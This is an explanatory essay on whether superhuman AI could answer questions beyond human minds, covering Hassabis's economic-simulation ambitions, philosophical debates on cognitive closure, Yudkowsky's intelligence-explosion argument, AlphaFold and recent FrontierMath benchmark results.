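# Whether superhuman AI could solve problems that are too hard for human minds

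## The claim that AI could solve what people cannot

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to answer questions that people have not been able to answer. Many of these questions are in natural science, such as how to cure cancer or what time is. Others are about society, such as what interest rates do to an economy, how to allocate food, and which economic policy is best. Economists and governments have worked on the social questions for generations, with plenty of data and large staffs, and still disagree about the answers. These AI developers hope that a more intelligent reasoner would get further.

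Whether superhuman AI could solve problems that people cannot depends on why those problems are hard. People may fail because they think too slowly, because nobody has the facts, or because they disagree about what they want. Greater intelligence is an obvious remedy for slow thinking, but a much less obvious one for missing facts or conflicting wants.

### Hassabis's two steps

The best-known version of the claim comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) in 2010. He told investors that he planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to "solve everything else". In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis recalled that the investors were confused and that he had meant the plan literally. Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities,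 and "everything else" meant, at the time, the big open questions of science and medicine. He now uses the phrase much more broadly and expects AI to help with most of the large problems that societies face, including climate, energy and disease. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had repeated the two steps to Fortune in February.

In a 2017 Financial Times article, *The mind in the machine*, Hassabis already listed macroeconomics, along with climate change and Alzheimer's disease, among the systems that people need to master but have not. He wrote that these systems are so complex that even the world's top scientists, clinicians and engineers can struggle to take in all the details a breakthrough would require. On this view, the obstacle is the limited capacity of experts, and a mind with greater capacity would be the natural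 solution.

The examples differ more than the diagnosis suggests. Publishing a theory about Alzheimer's disease does not change the disease, whereas an economy consists of people who can read forecasts about it and respond to them. Those people also disagree about what they want from the economy, while almost everyone agrees that a cure for Alzheimer's would be good. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made less contentious claims on a World Economic Forum podcast. He said that AI will help cure cancer, may help eradicate tropical diseases and will help people understand the universe. He also called the risks immense and grave. A person could accept all his predictions about AI's benefits and still doubt that it will settle an argument about taxes.

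### A simulated economy

Hassabis has proposed a specific way that AI could help with economics. He explained it in April 2026 at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital (the full conversation is in ChainCatcher's *Sequoia Interview with Hassabis*, 2026). His example was policymakers considering an interest rate rise of half a percentage point. They have theories about the effect, but they can test them only by raising the rate in the real world and watching what happens. They cannot rerun the same year a thousand times, half with the rise and half without.

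With an accurate simulator, they could do something close to that by raising the rate in some runs of a simulated economy, leaving it alone in others, and comparing the results. Hassabis thinks such sampling could lead to a new science that would improve decisions in fields where people now act under great uncertainty.

Hassabis has in mind a learned simulator of the economy, rather than one whose rules programmers write by hand. A machine-learning system studies records of how a system behaved until it can reproduce that behaviour, including regularities that nobody has put into equations. DeepMind already forecasts the weather this way. Researchers could draw as many samples as they like from such a simulator, and they might then extract explicit laws as compact as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Hassabis added that he does not know whether such laws exist for systems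 like an economy.

Demis Hassabis has long been interested in simulating societies. His game *Republic* (2003) was an attempt to simulate a whole country on home computers, and he now calls it overambitious. On DeepMind's podcast, transcribed as StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalled earlier experiments in which economists ran simple artificial agents on small grids. Given the right incentives and enough time, the agents developed markets and banks. He would like to run artificial societies millions of times from slightly different starting points to trace which small differences led to which outcomes.

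The boldest statement comes from *Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Big Breakthrough, 2050 and More!* (2026). Hassabis didn't think anyone could simulate the economy now. He called it arguably the most complex system of all, since it consists of people, companies and nation-states, but said an AI might learn to simulate it one day. He cited Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a character predicts the future from the behaviour of whole populations, and said that no human mind is good enough to do this but an AI might be. When the interviewer asked whether unlimited computing power would make the future predictable, he claimed only that one might predict the consequences of a decision taken today. Even this would be a large improvement on current practice as he described it, in which officials make enormous decisions from a few statistics and find out five years later that they caused a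 recession.

Hassabis also said that he knew of nobody who was directly simulating an economy, but some economists are. In *It's not complicated! Doyne Farmer on a Better Economics*, an episode of the Debunking Economics podcast, Farmer reports that the Bank of Italy and the Bank of Canada run an agent-based model of the whole economy, a simulation of many artificial households and firms that each follow their own rules. He says at least eight banks use versions of a housing model that he and his colleagues built between about 2010 and 2012. The central banks run the agent-based model alongside their older models rather than in place of them. Simulating an economy therefore doesn't require superhuman AI. Hassabis hopes AI will make simulations accurate enough for policymakers to predict what would happen in the real economy, but nobody has yet shown that an economy can be simulated that accurately.

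### What would count as a solution

Richard Socher, an AI researcher who runs the company you.com and is not sceptical about the technology, raises a different obstacle in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, an essay that the World Economic Forum published in January 2026. He argues that people must agree on what "solved" means before a machine can solve anything for them. A request to end economic inequality, for example, leaves open whether that means equal incomes or equal opportunities, and how much economic growth it is acceptable to give up for it.

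Hassabis's own criteria do not rule out this worry. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation between the Google executives Hassabis and Manyika, he lists what makes a problem suitable for present AI techniques. It must be possible to describe the problem as a search through a huge space of possible answers. There must be enough data to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can produce more data. There must also be a clear objective, such as a quantity to maximize or minimize.

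Protein folding, the problem behind his Nobel Prize, meets every condition. An average protein could take roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far too many to try one by one. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures that an AI system could learn from. The objective was to find the shape with the least free energy, the state a physical system tends to settle into. Economic policy also involves many possible choices, but economic history supplies few comparable cases, and "the best policy" has no defined meaning until somebody decides what to measure. A future system might need less data than today's do, but it would still need a defined objective.

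### Intelligence, superhuman AI and handing over

Both men talk about intelligence as something applied to problems, which is the most useful sense of the word here. It means the ability to find an answer or a course of action that meets a goal in a given situation. This ability is separate from consciousness, wisdom and kindness, so a highly intelligent system could pursue a foolish goal very effectively.

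A superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hassabis sets a lower bar for AGI, which in his definition only has to match the human mind. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a report on a January 2026 session at Davos, describes AGI as the ability to do everything a human could do at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, which comes close to superhuman AI. Socher uses "superintelligent AI" to mean systems that improve themselves repeatedly and take on complex, open-ended problems.

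According to Hassabis, AI had reached neither level by mid-2026. In a June interview, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), he described the field as on the cusp of AGI. At Stanford, he had predicted that AGI would arrive in about 2030, give or take a year. He also said there that AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user, had become really useful in people's work that year.

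The claim is about a machine that does not yet exist. Forecasts of its arrival do little to test whether it could solve what people cannot. One can assume that superhuman AI will arrive and still ask which questions it could answer.

People could rely on AI to three different degrees. The AI may advise, as when a central bank's committee asks it what a rate rise would do and then votes as the members see fit. It may draft the plan, proposing a path for interest rates over the coming year that the committee accepts or rejects. Or it may decide and act, setting the rate itself without a vote. The same error does more damage at each step, because fewer people have a chance to catch it. Most of what Hassabis says about economics concerns advice. He wants simulators that help people decide, and at Stanford he recommended that developers build the first AGI systems as tools. Showing that AI would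 give excellent advice about interest rates does not show that it should set them.

### Three examples

Interest rates, food and economic policy each look like one question and turn out to contain several.

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate that influences what households and firms pay to borrow. It usually raises the rate to slow spending and so hold down prices, at some risk to jobs. "What does a rate rise do?" is a question about cause and effect. To answer "What will happen to prices and employment if the bank raises the rate next month?", the bank needs a forecast that also accounts for other influences, such as the price of oil. To answer "Should the bank raise the rate?", it needs both that forecast and a view on how many lost jobs a given fall in inflation is worth. Two committee members who want the same outcome could vote differently because they expect different effects,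 and a perfect simulator would resolve that disagreement. It would not resolve a disagreement between members who accept the same forecast but weigh jobs and inflation differently.

Allocating food requires knowing how much there is, where it is, who needs it and how badly. Given those facts and a list of deliveries to make, finding the cheapest set of routes is a calculation that may be very long, but people can say exactly what they are asking for. Someone must also decide who goes short. Suppose that a relief agency has 100 tonnes of grain for two towns that need 80 tonnes each. Arithmetic cannot determine whether the agency should give each town 50 tonnes, fill the need of the poorer town first, or favour the town with more children. Any plan also has to account for farmers and traders, who may grow less or sell elsewhere once they learn what the plan will pay them.

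"Which economic policy is best?" is the broadest of the three questions. One part of it is what a policy would do, such as how a tax cut would change growth, employment and the incomes of the poor. Another is which result a country should prefer when one policy brings more growth and another brings less inequality. A third is who may choose on behalf of everyone else. If an AI answered the first part perfectly, a parliament would know the consequences of each option but could still disagree about which to choose.

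Whether AI could solve interest rates, food or policy has no single answer, because the parts of each problem are hard for different reasons. Some problems have answers that a computer could reach in principle, but only after more steps than any computer could take. In chaotic systems such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is worthless. People who hear a prediction may act on it and so make it false or true. Nobody can run the same economy twice, with and without a rate rise, so the available data may fit several rival explanations equally well. Much of what a planner would need to know is spread among millions of people, some of whom have reason to hide it and some of whom could not put it into words. People also disagree about what an economy is for.

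## What it means for a question to be beyond human reach

"Too hard for human minds" can describe different situations. A question may be too hard for a schoolteacher but easy for a physicist, or too hard for every living physicist but easy for their successors in fifty years. It may also be one that no human will ever answer, because the human brain cannot form the ideas that the answer requires. A superhuman AI with a different kind of mind would have its clearest advantage on questions of this last kind. There are good reasons to think that questions about interest rates, food and economic policy are not among them.

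### One brain, or many people with tools

A question that is too hard for any one person may still be within reach of people working together. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists detected with a giant collider. Physicists understand it collectively because each knows a part and can rely on colleagues for the rest.

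People also think with tools. Human eyes cannot see X-rays, but film turns them into visible pictures. Writing extends memory, and climate scientists use computers for calculations that no brain could hold. In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Maarten Boudry imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and finding an ape without writing, mathematics or instruments. They might have reported that this creature would never know about bacteria or the curvature of space. Human biology has not changed since then, but people now know about both because they developed tools that extend what the brain can do alone.

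### Unsolved and unsolvable questions

Philosophers call a mind cognitively closed to a subject when its makeup prevents it from ever forming the true theory of that subject. This is a much stronger claim than that nobody has found the theory yet. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set three conditions for a failure to count as closure. The obstacle must lie in the inquirer's own mind. It must hold in principle, not just because people lack time, money or interest. It must be complete, so that the mind can never reach the true theory.

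The obstacle must lie in the mind, which excludes the many questions that greater intelligence would not help answer. No observer on Earth, however intelligent, can see anything beyond the edge of the visible universe. If some physical processes are truly random, even a perfect mind could not predict their outcomes. Some mathematical problems also cannot be solved by any possible computer program.

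Human inquiry could also slow down without ever reaching an absolute limit. Boudry and colleagues think this is more likely, with researchers spending more and more effort on smaller and smaller advances. People could in principle answer a question that would take them ten thousand years, but not in time for anyone who needs the answer soon. An AI that answered it in a week would be extremely useful.

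### Finding, checking and grasping an answer

A question may be beyond human reach because people cannot find an answer, check one or understand one, and they can fail at any of these while succeeding at the others. Suppose someone multiplies two ten-digit prime numbers and shows a friend only the result. The friend could spend a lifetime with a pencil looking for the original pair, but could check a suggested pair in minutes by multiplying them.

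Other answers are easy to understand but hard to check. Any newspaper reader can follow the claim "If the central bank had raised its rate last spring, prices would now be one per cent lower", but nobody can go back to last spring to find out whether it is true.

People can also have a correct answer without grasping it the way they grasp an everyday fact. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can count its edges and work out its symmetries, but they probably cannot picture one. An extreme case is the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, though the aliens who built it have no idea what this means.

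### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky calls a question a "problem" if human minds are equipped to solve it in principle and a "mystery" if they are not. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) argues that mysteries exist by comparing the mind to the body. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. He expects that whatever equips the mind for some kinds of thought will also leave it unfit for others. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky regards it as a truism that some things are beyond them.

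A mystery in this sense is always a mystery for a particular kind of creature. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot match unaided. Chomsky adds that a differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple. A superhuman AI could be such an intelligence, though he was not writing about AI.

The comparison with rats is a good reason to believe that the human mind has limits, but it doesn't show where they are. Rats also don't build instruments, so their failure in the maze is weak evidence about how far a species that does build them can go. Chomsky grants that people can sometimes match the navigation of insects by using instruments.

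### McGinn's argument for cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn applied Chomsky's distinction to the question of how the brain produces consciousness. He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory.

McGinn thinks that a mind can notice a problem and still be unable to form the solution. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could observe that the pressure of a gas goes up with its temperature and wonder why. It could never arrive at the explanation, because it has never perceived a molecule. His argument that people are in a similar position with consciousness runs as follows:

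1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. Brains plainly cause conscious states, and McGinn rules out miracles, as biologists do when they ask how life came from lifeless matter.
2. People could discover this property only by examining their own consciousness or by studying the brain.
3. Examining one's own consciousness does not reveal it. Introspection acquaints people with pain, but not with how pain depends on the brain.
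4. Looking at the brain does not reveal it either. The senses present objects laid out in space, and no spatial feature that anyone can imagine would make it clear why a brain is conscious.
5. Reasoning from what the senses present yields only more concepts of the same general kind. People formed the idea of a molecule by thinking of ordinary objects on a smaller scale. To explain physical observations of the brain, they will only ever need further physical concepts.
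6. People therefore cannot form the concept of the property, and they are closed to the theory that explains consciousness.

McGinn supports the conclusion with the example of bats. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. People would need a concept of that experience to understand the theory, but McGinn thinks only a creature that has such experiences can form one.

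A problem that one kind of mind cannot solve may be solvable by another, as arithmetic is beyond armadillos but not people. McGinn leaves open whether any possible mind could explain consciousness, but he firmly denies that a large increase in general intelligence would be enough. In his view, humans with far bigger brains would be just as puzzled if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem might have to think about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on either source. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor described the difficulty as people being either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way", and suggested that these may amount to the same thing. For AI, they could be quite different. If McGinn is right, a system that thought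 as people do, only faster, would be no better able to explain consciousness.

The claim about reasoning from the senses is a weak point in the argument. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, objects that scientists did not form concepts such as energy, spin and valence by analogy with objects in space. If they could form such concepts for matter, McGinn needs to explain why they could never do so for consciousness. He can't rely on the long record of failure, which he calls suggestive but not conclusive. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further and says that the closure thesis is an intuition rather than a proper argument, as McGinn acknowledges.

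### Questions that people cannot ask

McGinn's later essay *Interrogative Closure* extended the idea from answers to questions. A creature needs the right concepts to ask a question, and it may lack them. McGinn suggests that an animal might wonder what the sun is but cannot ask what explains the sun's movements. In the extreme form of this closure, a mind cannot ask the question at all. In the moderate form, it can ask only a garbled version, like a child who wants to know why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday.

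McGinn suspects that the usual question about consciousness is garbled. People ask how the mind "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, using words borrowed from other subjects, such as buildings and weather. They may have no concept for the real relation. He can't produce a clear example of a question closed to humans, because a question that someone could state properly would not be closed to them.

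Boudry reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a debate that there are many animals that cannot ask a question, but none that understands a question and is built so that it can never answer it. A dog will never work out whether there is a largest prime number, but it will never understand the question either. People do seem to understand many of the questions they cannot answer, so a comparison with dogs gives little reason to think that people can never answer them.

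### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. A mind is representationally closed to something if it can never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if it can never get an intuitive sense of understanding that theory. McGinn tries to establish representational closure, but much of his evidence is that the relation between mind and brain baffles people, which shows at most that they are psychologically closed.

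A feeling of understanding is a poor test of whether an answer is right. For a century, physicists have used the equations of quantum theory to describe the behaviour of particles with great accuracy, although hardly anyone can make sense of the theory's claim that a particle can be in two places at once. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre of the heavens, is false, yet a student can understand it perfectly well.

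Chomsky finds the same gap in Isaac Newton's physics. Seventeenth-century scientists wanted to explain nature as a machine whose parts move one another by contact. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, an idea he himself called absurd, and nobody ever made it intelligible by the old standard. Physicists gradually stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. Chomsky takes this as a sign that nature exceeds human understanding. He may be right, but people did find the law of gravity and check it.

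The reply is strongest against McGinn's claim that no spatial feature of the brain could explain consciousness, because his evidence is that people cannot imagine one that would. It is weaker against his claim about where concepts come from, and a critic needs Pérez's examples from physics to answer that claim. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind can understand everything.

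Boudry and colleagues later argued that anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery should show that no combination of instruments, mathematics, computers and collaborators could bring people any closer to an answer. This is a fair demand of someone who is certain that a particular question is beyond human reach. But it can't establish that every question is within reach, because nobody could check every combination, even for a question where all of them would fail. Science's successes can't establish this either, because they include only the questions that people managed to answer.

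### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford, holds that people can explain anything that can be explained. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) draws on the theory of computing. Mathematicians discovered in the 1930s that a single machine could perform any computation that any other machine can. Deutsch regards this "jump to universality" as a turning point in human culture, according to a review of the book in Times Higher Education. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory.

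Deutsch thinks that people are universal in a similar way when they explain things. They guess at an explanation, criticise it and try again, and they can use this method on any subject. They may run short of speed or memory, but they can make up for this with tools. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he says that people have long done this with pencil and paper and can now do it with computers. He also expects an AI to be a universal explainer. On this view, a superhuman AI might be far quicker than people, but it could never have an explanation that people could not understand.

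Chomsky replies that endless progress can still have limits, just as there are infinitely many English sentences but none of them is Greek. People could keep improving their explanations forever without reaching one that requires a concept they cannot form.

Participants in the online discussion raise difficulties about tools. A universal computer needs unlimited memory, which neither a person nor an AI has. A person can also carry out a calculation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who gives sensible replies to Chinese messages by following written instructions, without knowing a word of the language. Similarly, people might run a correct theory step by step on a computer and have no idea why it works. A computer also differs from an explainer, because it runs a program that somebody gives it, while an explainer has to invent the explanation.

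Universality in computing is therefore better evidence that people could use a correct theory than that they could find or understand it. To argue that they could also find and understand it, Deutsch needs his further claim about guessing and criticism, which the history of science supports but does not prove.

### Four test cases

Pérez uses Thales's theorem, a result in elementary geometry, as an example of a mystery for a cockroach. A cockroach cannot discover, check or understand the theorem, or even wonder whether it is true. A million cockroaches working together would do no better. Children learn the theorem at school, so it is not difficult in itself.

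Quantum theory is different because people have discovered and tested it. Whether they understand it depends on what counts as understanding. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, but physicists use it every day. Boudry and colleagues think quantum theory poses a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky. If human minds are closed to the quantum world, then being closed to something does not prevent people from having an accurate theory of it. If they are not closed to it, then people's bewilderment about consciousness is only weak evidence that their minds are closed to consciousness. Strange ideas can also become more familiar with time, as the idea that the Earth moves has.

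Consciousness is a better candidate for a mystery. People have no accepted theory of it, and McGinn may be right that they have not even asked the question properly. If a superhuman AI found the true theory, people might, on Vlerick and Boudry's view, be able to write it down and test its predictions even if it never made intuitive sense to them. On McGinn's view, they could not understand its central concept even with the text in front of them.

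A member of a central bank's committee can understand the possible effects of an interest rate rise on prices, but she can't tell which one will occur. After a rise of half a percentage point, prices two years later might be one per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, 0.1 per cent lower, or no lower at all. She can write down these possible answers, and a long enough list will contain the correct one. The question is therefore not beyond her in the way that Thales's theorem is beyond a cockroach, which can't list possible answers.

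Economists disagree about what rate rises do, but that does not necessarily make the question a mystery. The disagreement might seem to be a sign of one because Chomsky has suggested that convergence is a mark of the human capacity for science, according to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021). However, people can also fail to converge because the evidence does not settle which of several clear answers is right. If a superhuman AI with the same evidence could not settle the question either, the obstacle would not lie in human minds, and the question would not be a case of closure.

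Closure could still affect economics in a more limited way. The best explanation of how an economy works might involve concepts that no economist can form, just as the usual talk of the mind "emerging" might be a poor substitute for the right idea. People would be unable to grasp that explanation, but they could understand a forecast derived from it, because the forecast would be about prices and jobs.

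The other economic examples are not mysteries either. The relief agency with too little grain for two towns can list the ways of dividing it, and voters can list the policies on offer and say which results they would prefer. Pérez notes that McGinn calls questions of ethics and politics "issues" and separates them from both problems and mysteries. "Which economic policy is best?" is partly an issue in this sense.

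### Answers from a machine that people built

If computers count as human tools, an AI's discoveries could be called human discoveries. A summary of Deutsch's argument on the website Fourmilab includes instruments, computers and perhaps even intellectually superior descendants among the means by which people can explain everything. On this definition, no AI could ever answer a question beyond human reach, because any question it answered would count as within reach. That conclusion follows from the definition alone, and it leaves open whether a central bank, for example, would learn anything from an AI that it could not learn without one.

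It is more useful to compare what people could do with a superhuman AI to what they could do with all their other tools. People may be able to answer some questions only with such an AI. For those questions, we can ask which part of the work the AI did and what people got back from it. Climate scientists cannot follow every step of a simulation, but they chose the equations and can compare the results with the weather. In the online discussion of Deutsch, one participant observes that a pencil helped Einstein because the important results went back into his brain, where he could keep reasoning with them.

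An AI could choose a question, find and check the answer, and then give people a recommendation they can follow but not explain. This already happens on a small scale with computer proofs too long for anyone to read through. People would have found the answer only in the sense that they built the machine that found it. They would not understand the answer and might not be able to check it.

### Recognising a closed question

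People might have trouble recognising that a question was closed to them, even if an AI could answer it. McGinn says that such closure "never announces itself". A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a similar point against Deutsch, arguing that if there is something humans cannot think of, they cannot discover this limit by thinking of it. Confusion is not a reliable sign of closure, since quantum theory confuses people who use it successfully. Nor does a lack of confusion show that a question is within reach, since geometry does not confuse a cockroach, which cannot understand it.

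Chomsky nevertheless thinks that people can investigate their own limits by experiment, as they do with other animals, and an AI would give them a new way to do it. Suppose the AI's predictions, for example about laboratory experiments, kept coming true, but the best scientists spent decades trying to learn the theory behind them, with every aid the AI could devise, and failed. That would be good evidence that they could not grasp the theory. If they could still write it down and calculate with it, they would be psychologically closed to it but not representationally closed. If they couldn't do even that, the case for cognitive closure would be much stronger than it is for any question today.

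This test works only where the theory has consequences that people can observe. A rat that followed a person through the prime-number maze could learn that the person always found the food, without learning anything about primes. If an AI stated a truth with no such consequences, people could not tell it from nonsense. They also could not take the AI's word that a subject was beyond them, because an AI with no answer could say the same thing.

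## Why a more intelligent system might succeed where people fail

An AI might do better than people on interest rates or food without having any concept that people lack. It might only need to think faster, remember more or keep more of the problem in view at once. The main argument for expecting superhuman AI to succeed where people fail appeals to ordinary advantages like these:

1. Some problems remain unsolved because human minds are slow, forgetful, too few, or poor at holding many variables at once.
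2. An AI can exceed people in each of these respects.
3. An AI should therefore be able to solve those problems.

The conclusion covers only problems that are hard for the reasons in the first premise. Anyone who applies it to interest rates must also assume that economists disagree about them only for those reasons. A problem can also be hard for two reasons at once. If a detective is slow and a key witness is dead, a faster detective will get through the evidence sooner but may still never solve the case.

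### Are the premises true?

Some problems fit the first premise. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed well over a thousand questions, more than the available mathematicians could work on. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that such discoveries would have come earlier if there had been more researchers who were good at making connections.

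The second premise is easiest to accept for speed and numbers. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because a given model becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. These figures extrapolate recent trends, which may not last.

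In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a machine that is "smarter than humans", because he thinks intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a person. Today's AI systems also have uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

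Kelly's point counts against assuming that a system with superhuman speed and memory must also have superhuman judgement. Extra copies of the system may not improve its judgement either, because they are likely to share its blind spots. Kelly's point does not refute the second premise, though, which is that an AI can exceed people in each of several separate abilities.

### Humans and other apes

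An AI could exceed people in every respect on the list and still do only slightly better on a particular problem. Amodei suggests thinking about this the way economists think about hiring. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Similarly, the returns to intelligence on a task are how much the result improves when whoever does it becomes more intelligent and nothing else changes.

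Comparing humans with other apes suggests that greater intelligence can bring enormous returns. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cell. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, but humans have wiped out smallpox and walked on the Moon. If a modest difference between brains can matter this much, a machine as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees might do things that no human would think of attempting.

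This inference has two problems. First, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from what people have taught one another over the past 40,000 years, not from any change in their brains. An AI could accumulate knowledge too, and copies could share it faster than people can, but this advantage would come as much from communication as from individual intelligence. Second, the step from ape to human may be one that cannot happen again. If David Deutsch is right that people can already explain anything that can be explained, a more intelligent machine would be faster than people but would not surpass them as people surpass chimpanzees.

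How much intelligence helps also depends on the task. A person is much better than a chimpanzee at designing a bridge but no better at predicting a fair coin toss. To know whether a superhuman AI would do much better than economists, we need to know how far economic questions are like the coin toss, which more intelligence doesn't help predict.

### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer machine, which could design a cleverer one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much each round of improvement would contribute to the next. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one, grows at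 a controllable rate if *k* is slightly above one, and causes an explosion if *k* is far above one.

An AI whose *k* is below one would soon stop improving. Suppose *w* units of thinking improve the system by only the base-10 logarithm of *w*, so that 1,000 units produce an improvement worth 3 units. If the AI adds those 3 units to its original 1,000, the improvement rises only to about 3.001, so reinvesting has gained it almost nothing. Under these conditions, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. If *k* were slightly above one, AI systems would gradually speed up economic growth, and if it were far above one, a single system could become vastly more intelligent in a short time.

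Yudkowsky defends the last possibility with evidence from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort than the one before, later gains should have taken far longer. But the evolution from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the evolution from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified. He adds that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software, so he expects it to progress much faster than people have.

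This argument is about how intelligent a machine could become, and it doesn't show whether that machine could answer a particular question. For example, a system that improved itself a thousandfold would still have only one history of the world economy to learn from.

Comparing researchers with one another gives more direct evidence. They differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Luck and funding may explain some of this, but the gap still suggests that being somewhat cleverer can help a great deal in research.

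### AlphaFold

The clearest case of a machine handling more variables than people can is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that won Hassabis his Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

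AlphaFold takes the order of a protein's amino acids and looks up related proteins in other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines many such clues to predict the position of every atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 150,000 known structures, repeatedly adjusting it to bring its predictions closer to the measured shapes.

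In 2020, the organisers of a scientific competition tested AlphaFold on proteins whose measured shapes had not yet been published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for some 200 million proteins, more than a thousand times as many as biologists had measured.

A problem can be far beyond unaided human minds without requiring superhuman AI. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, which no group of people could have done by thinking, but it is not a general intelligence and doesn't explain the steps by which the protein folds. In Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction only after it has greatly improved itself. AlphaFold, a specialised program, solved it seven years after he described this scenario.

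### The record in mathematics

Mathematics is a test of more general systems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were thrilled that a model had scored 55 per cent on simple word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent on the same test.

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released a much harder test, FrontierMath, and the leading models solved less than 2 per cent of it. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a piece of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best score at launch was about 5 per cent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).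 A few days later it was 6.3 per cent, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a table of collected test results, ranks a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, first with a perfect score in a test that Epoch ran.

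The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the organisation corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7 in June 2026. At most 19 problems were faulty, too few to explain why the first models failed on about 95% of the test.

OpenAI also paid for the test and can see some of the problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. The gap may be due to chance, but a model that had learned the answers would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

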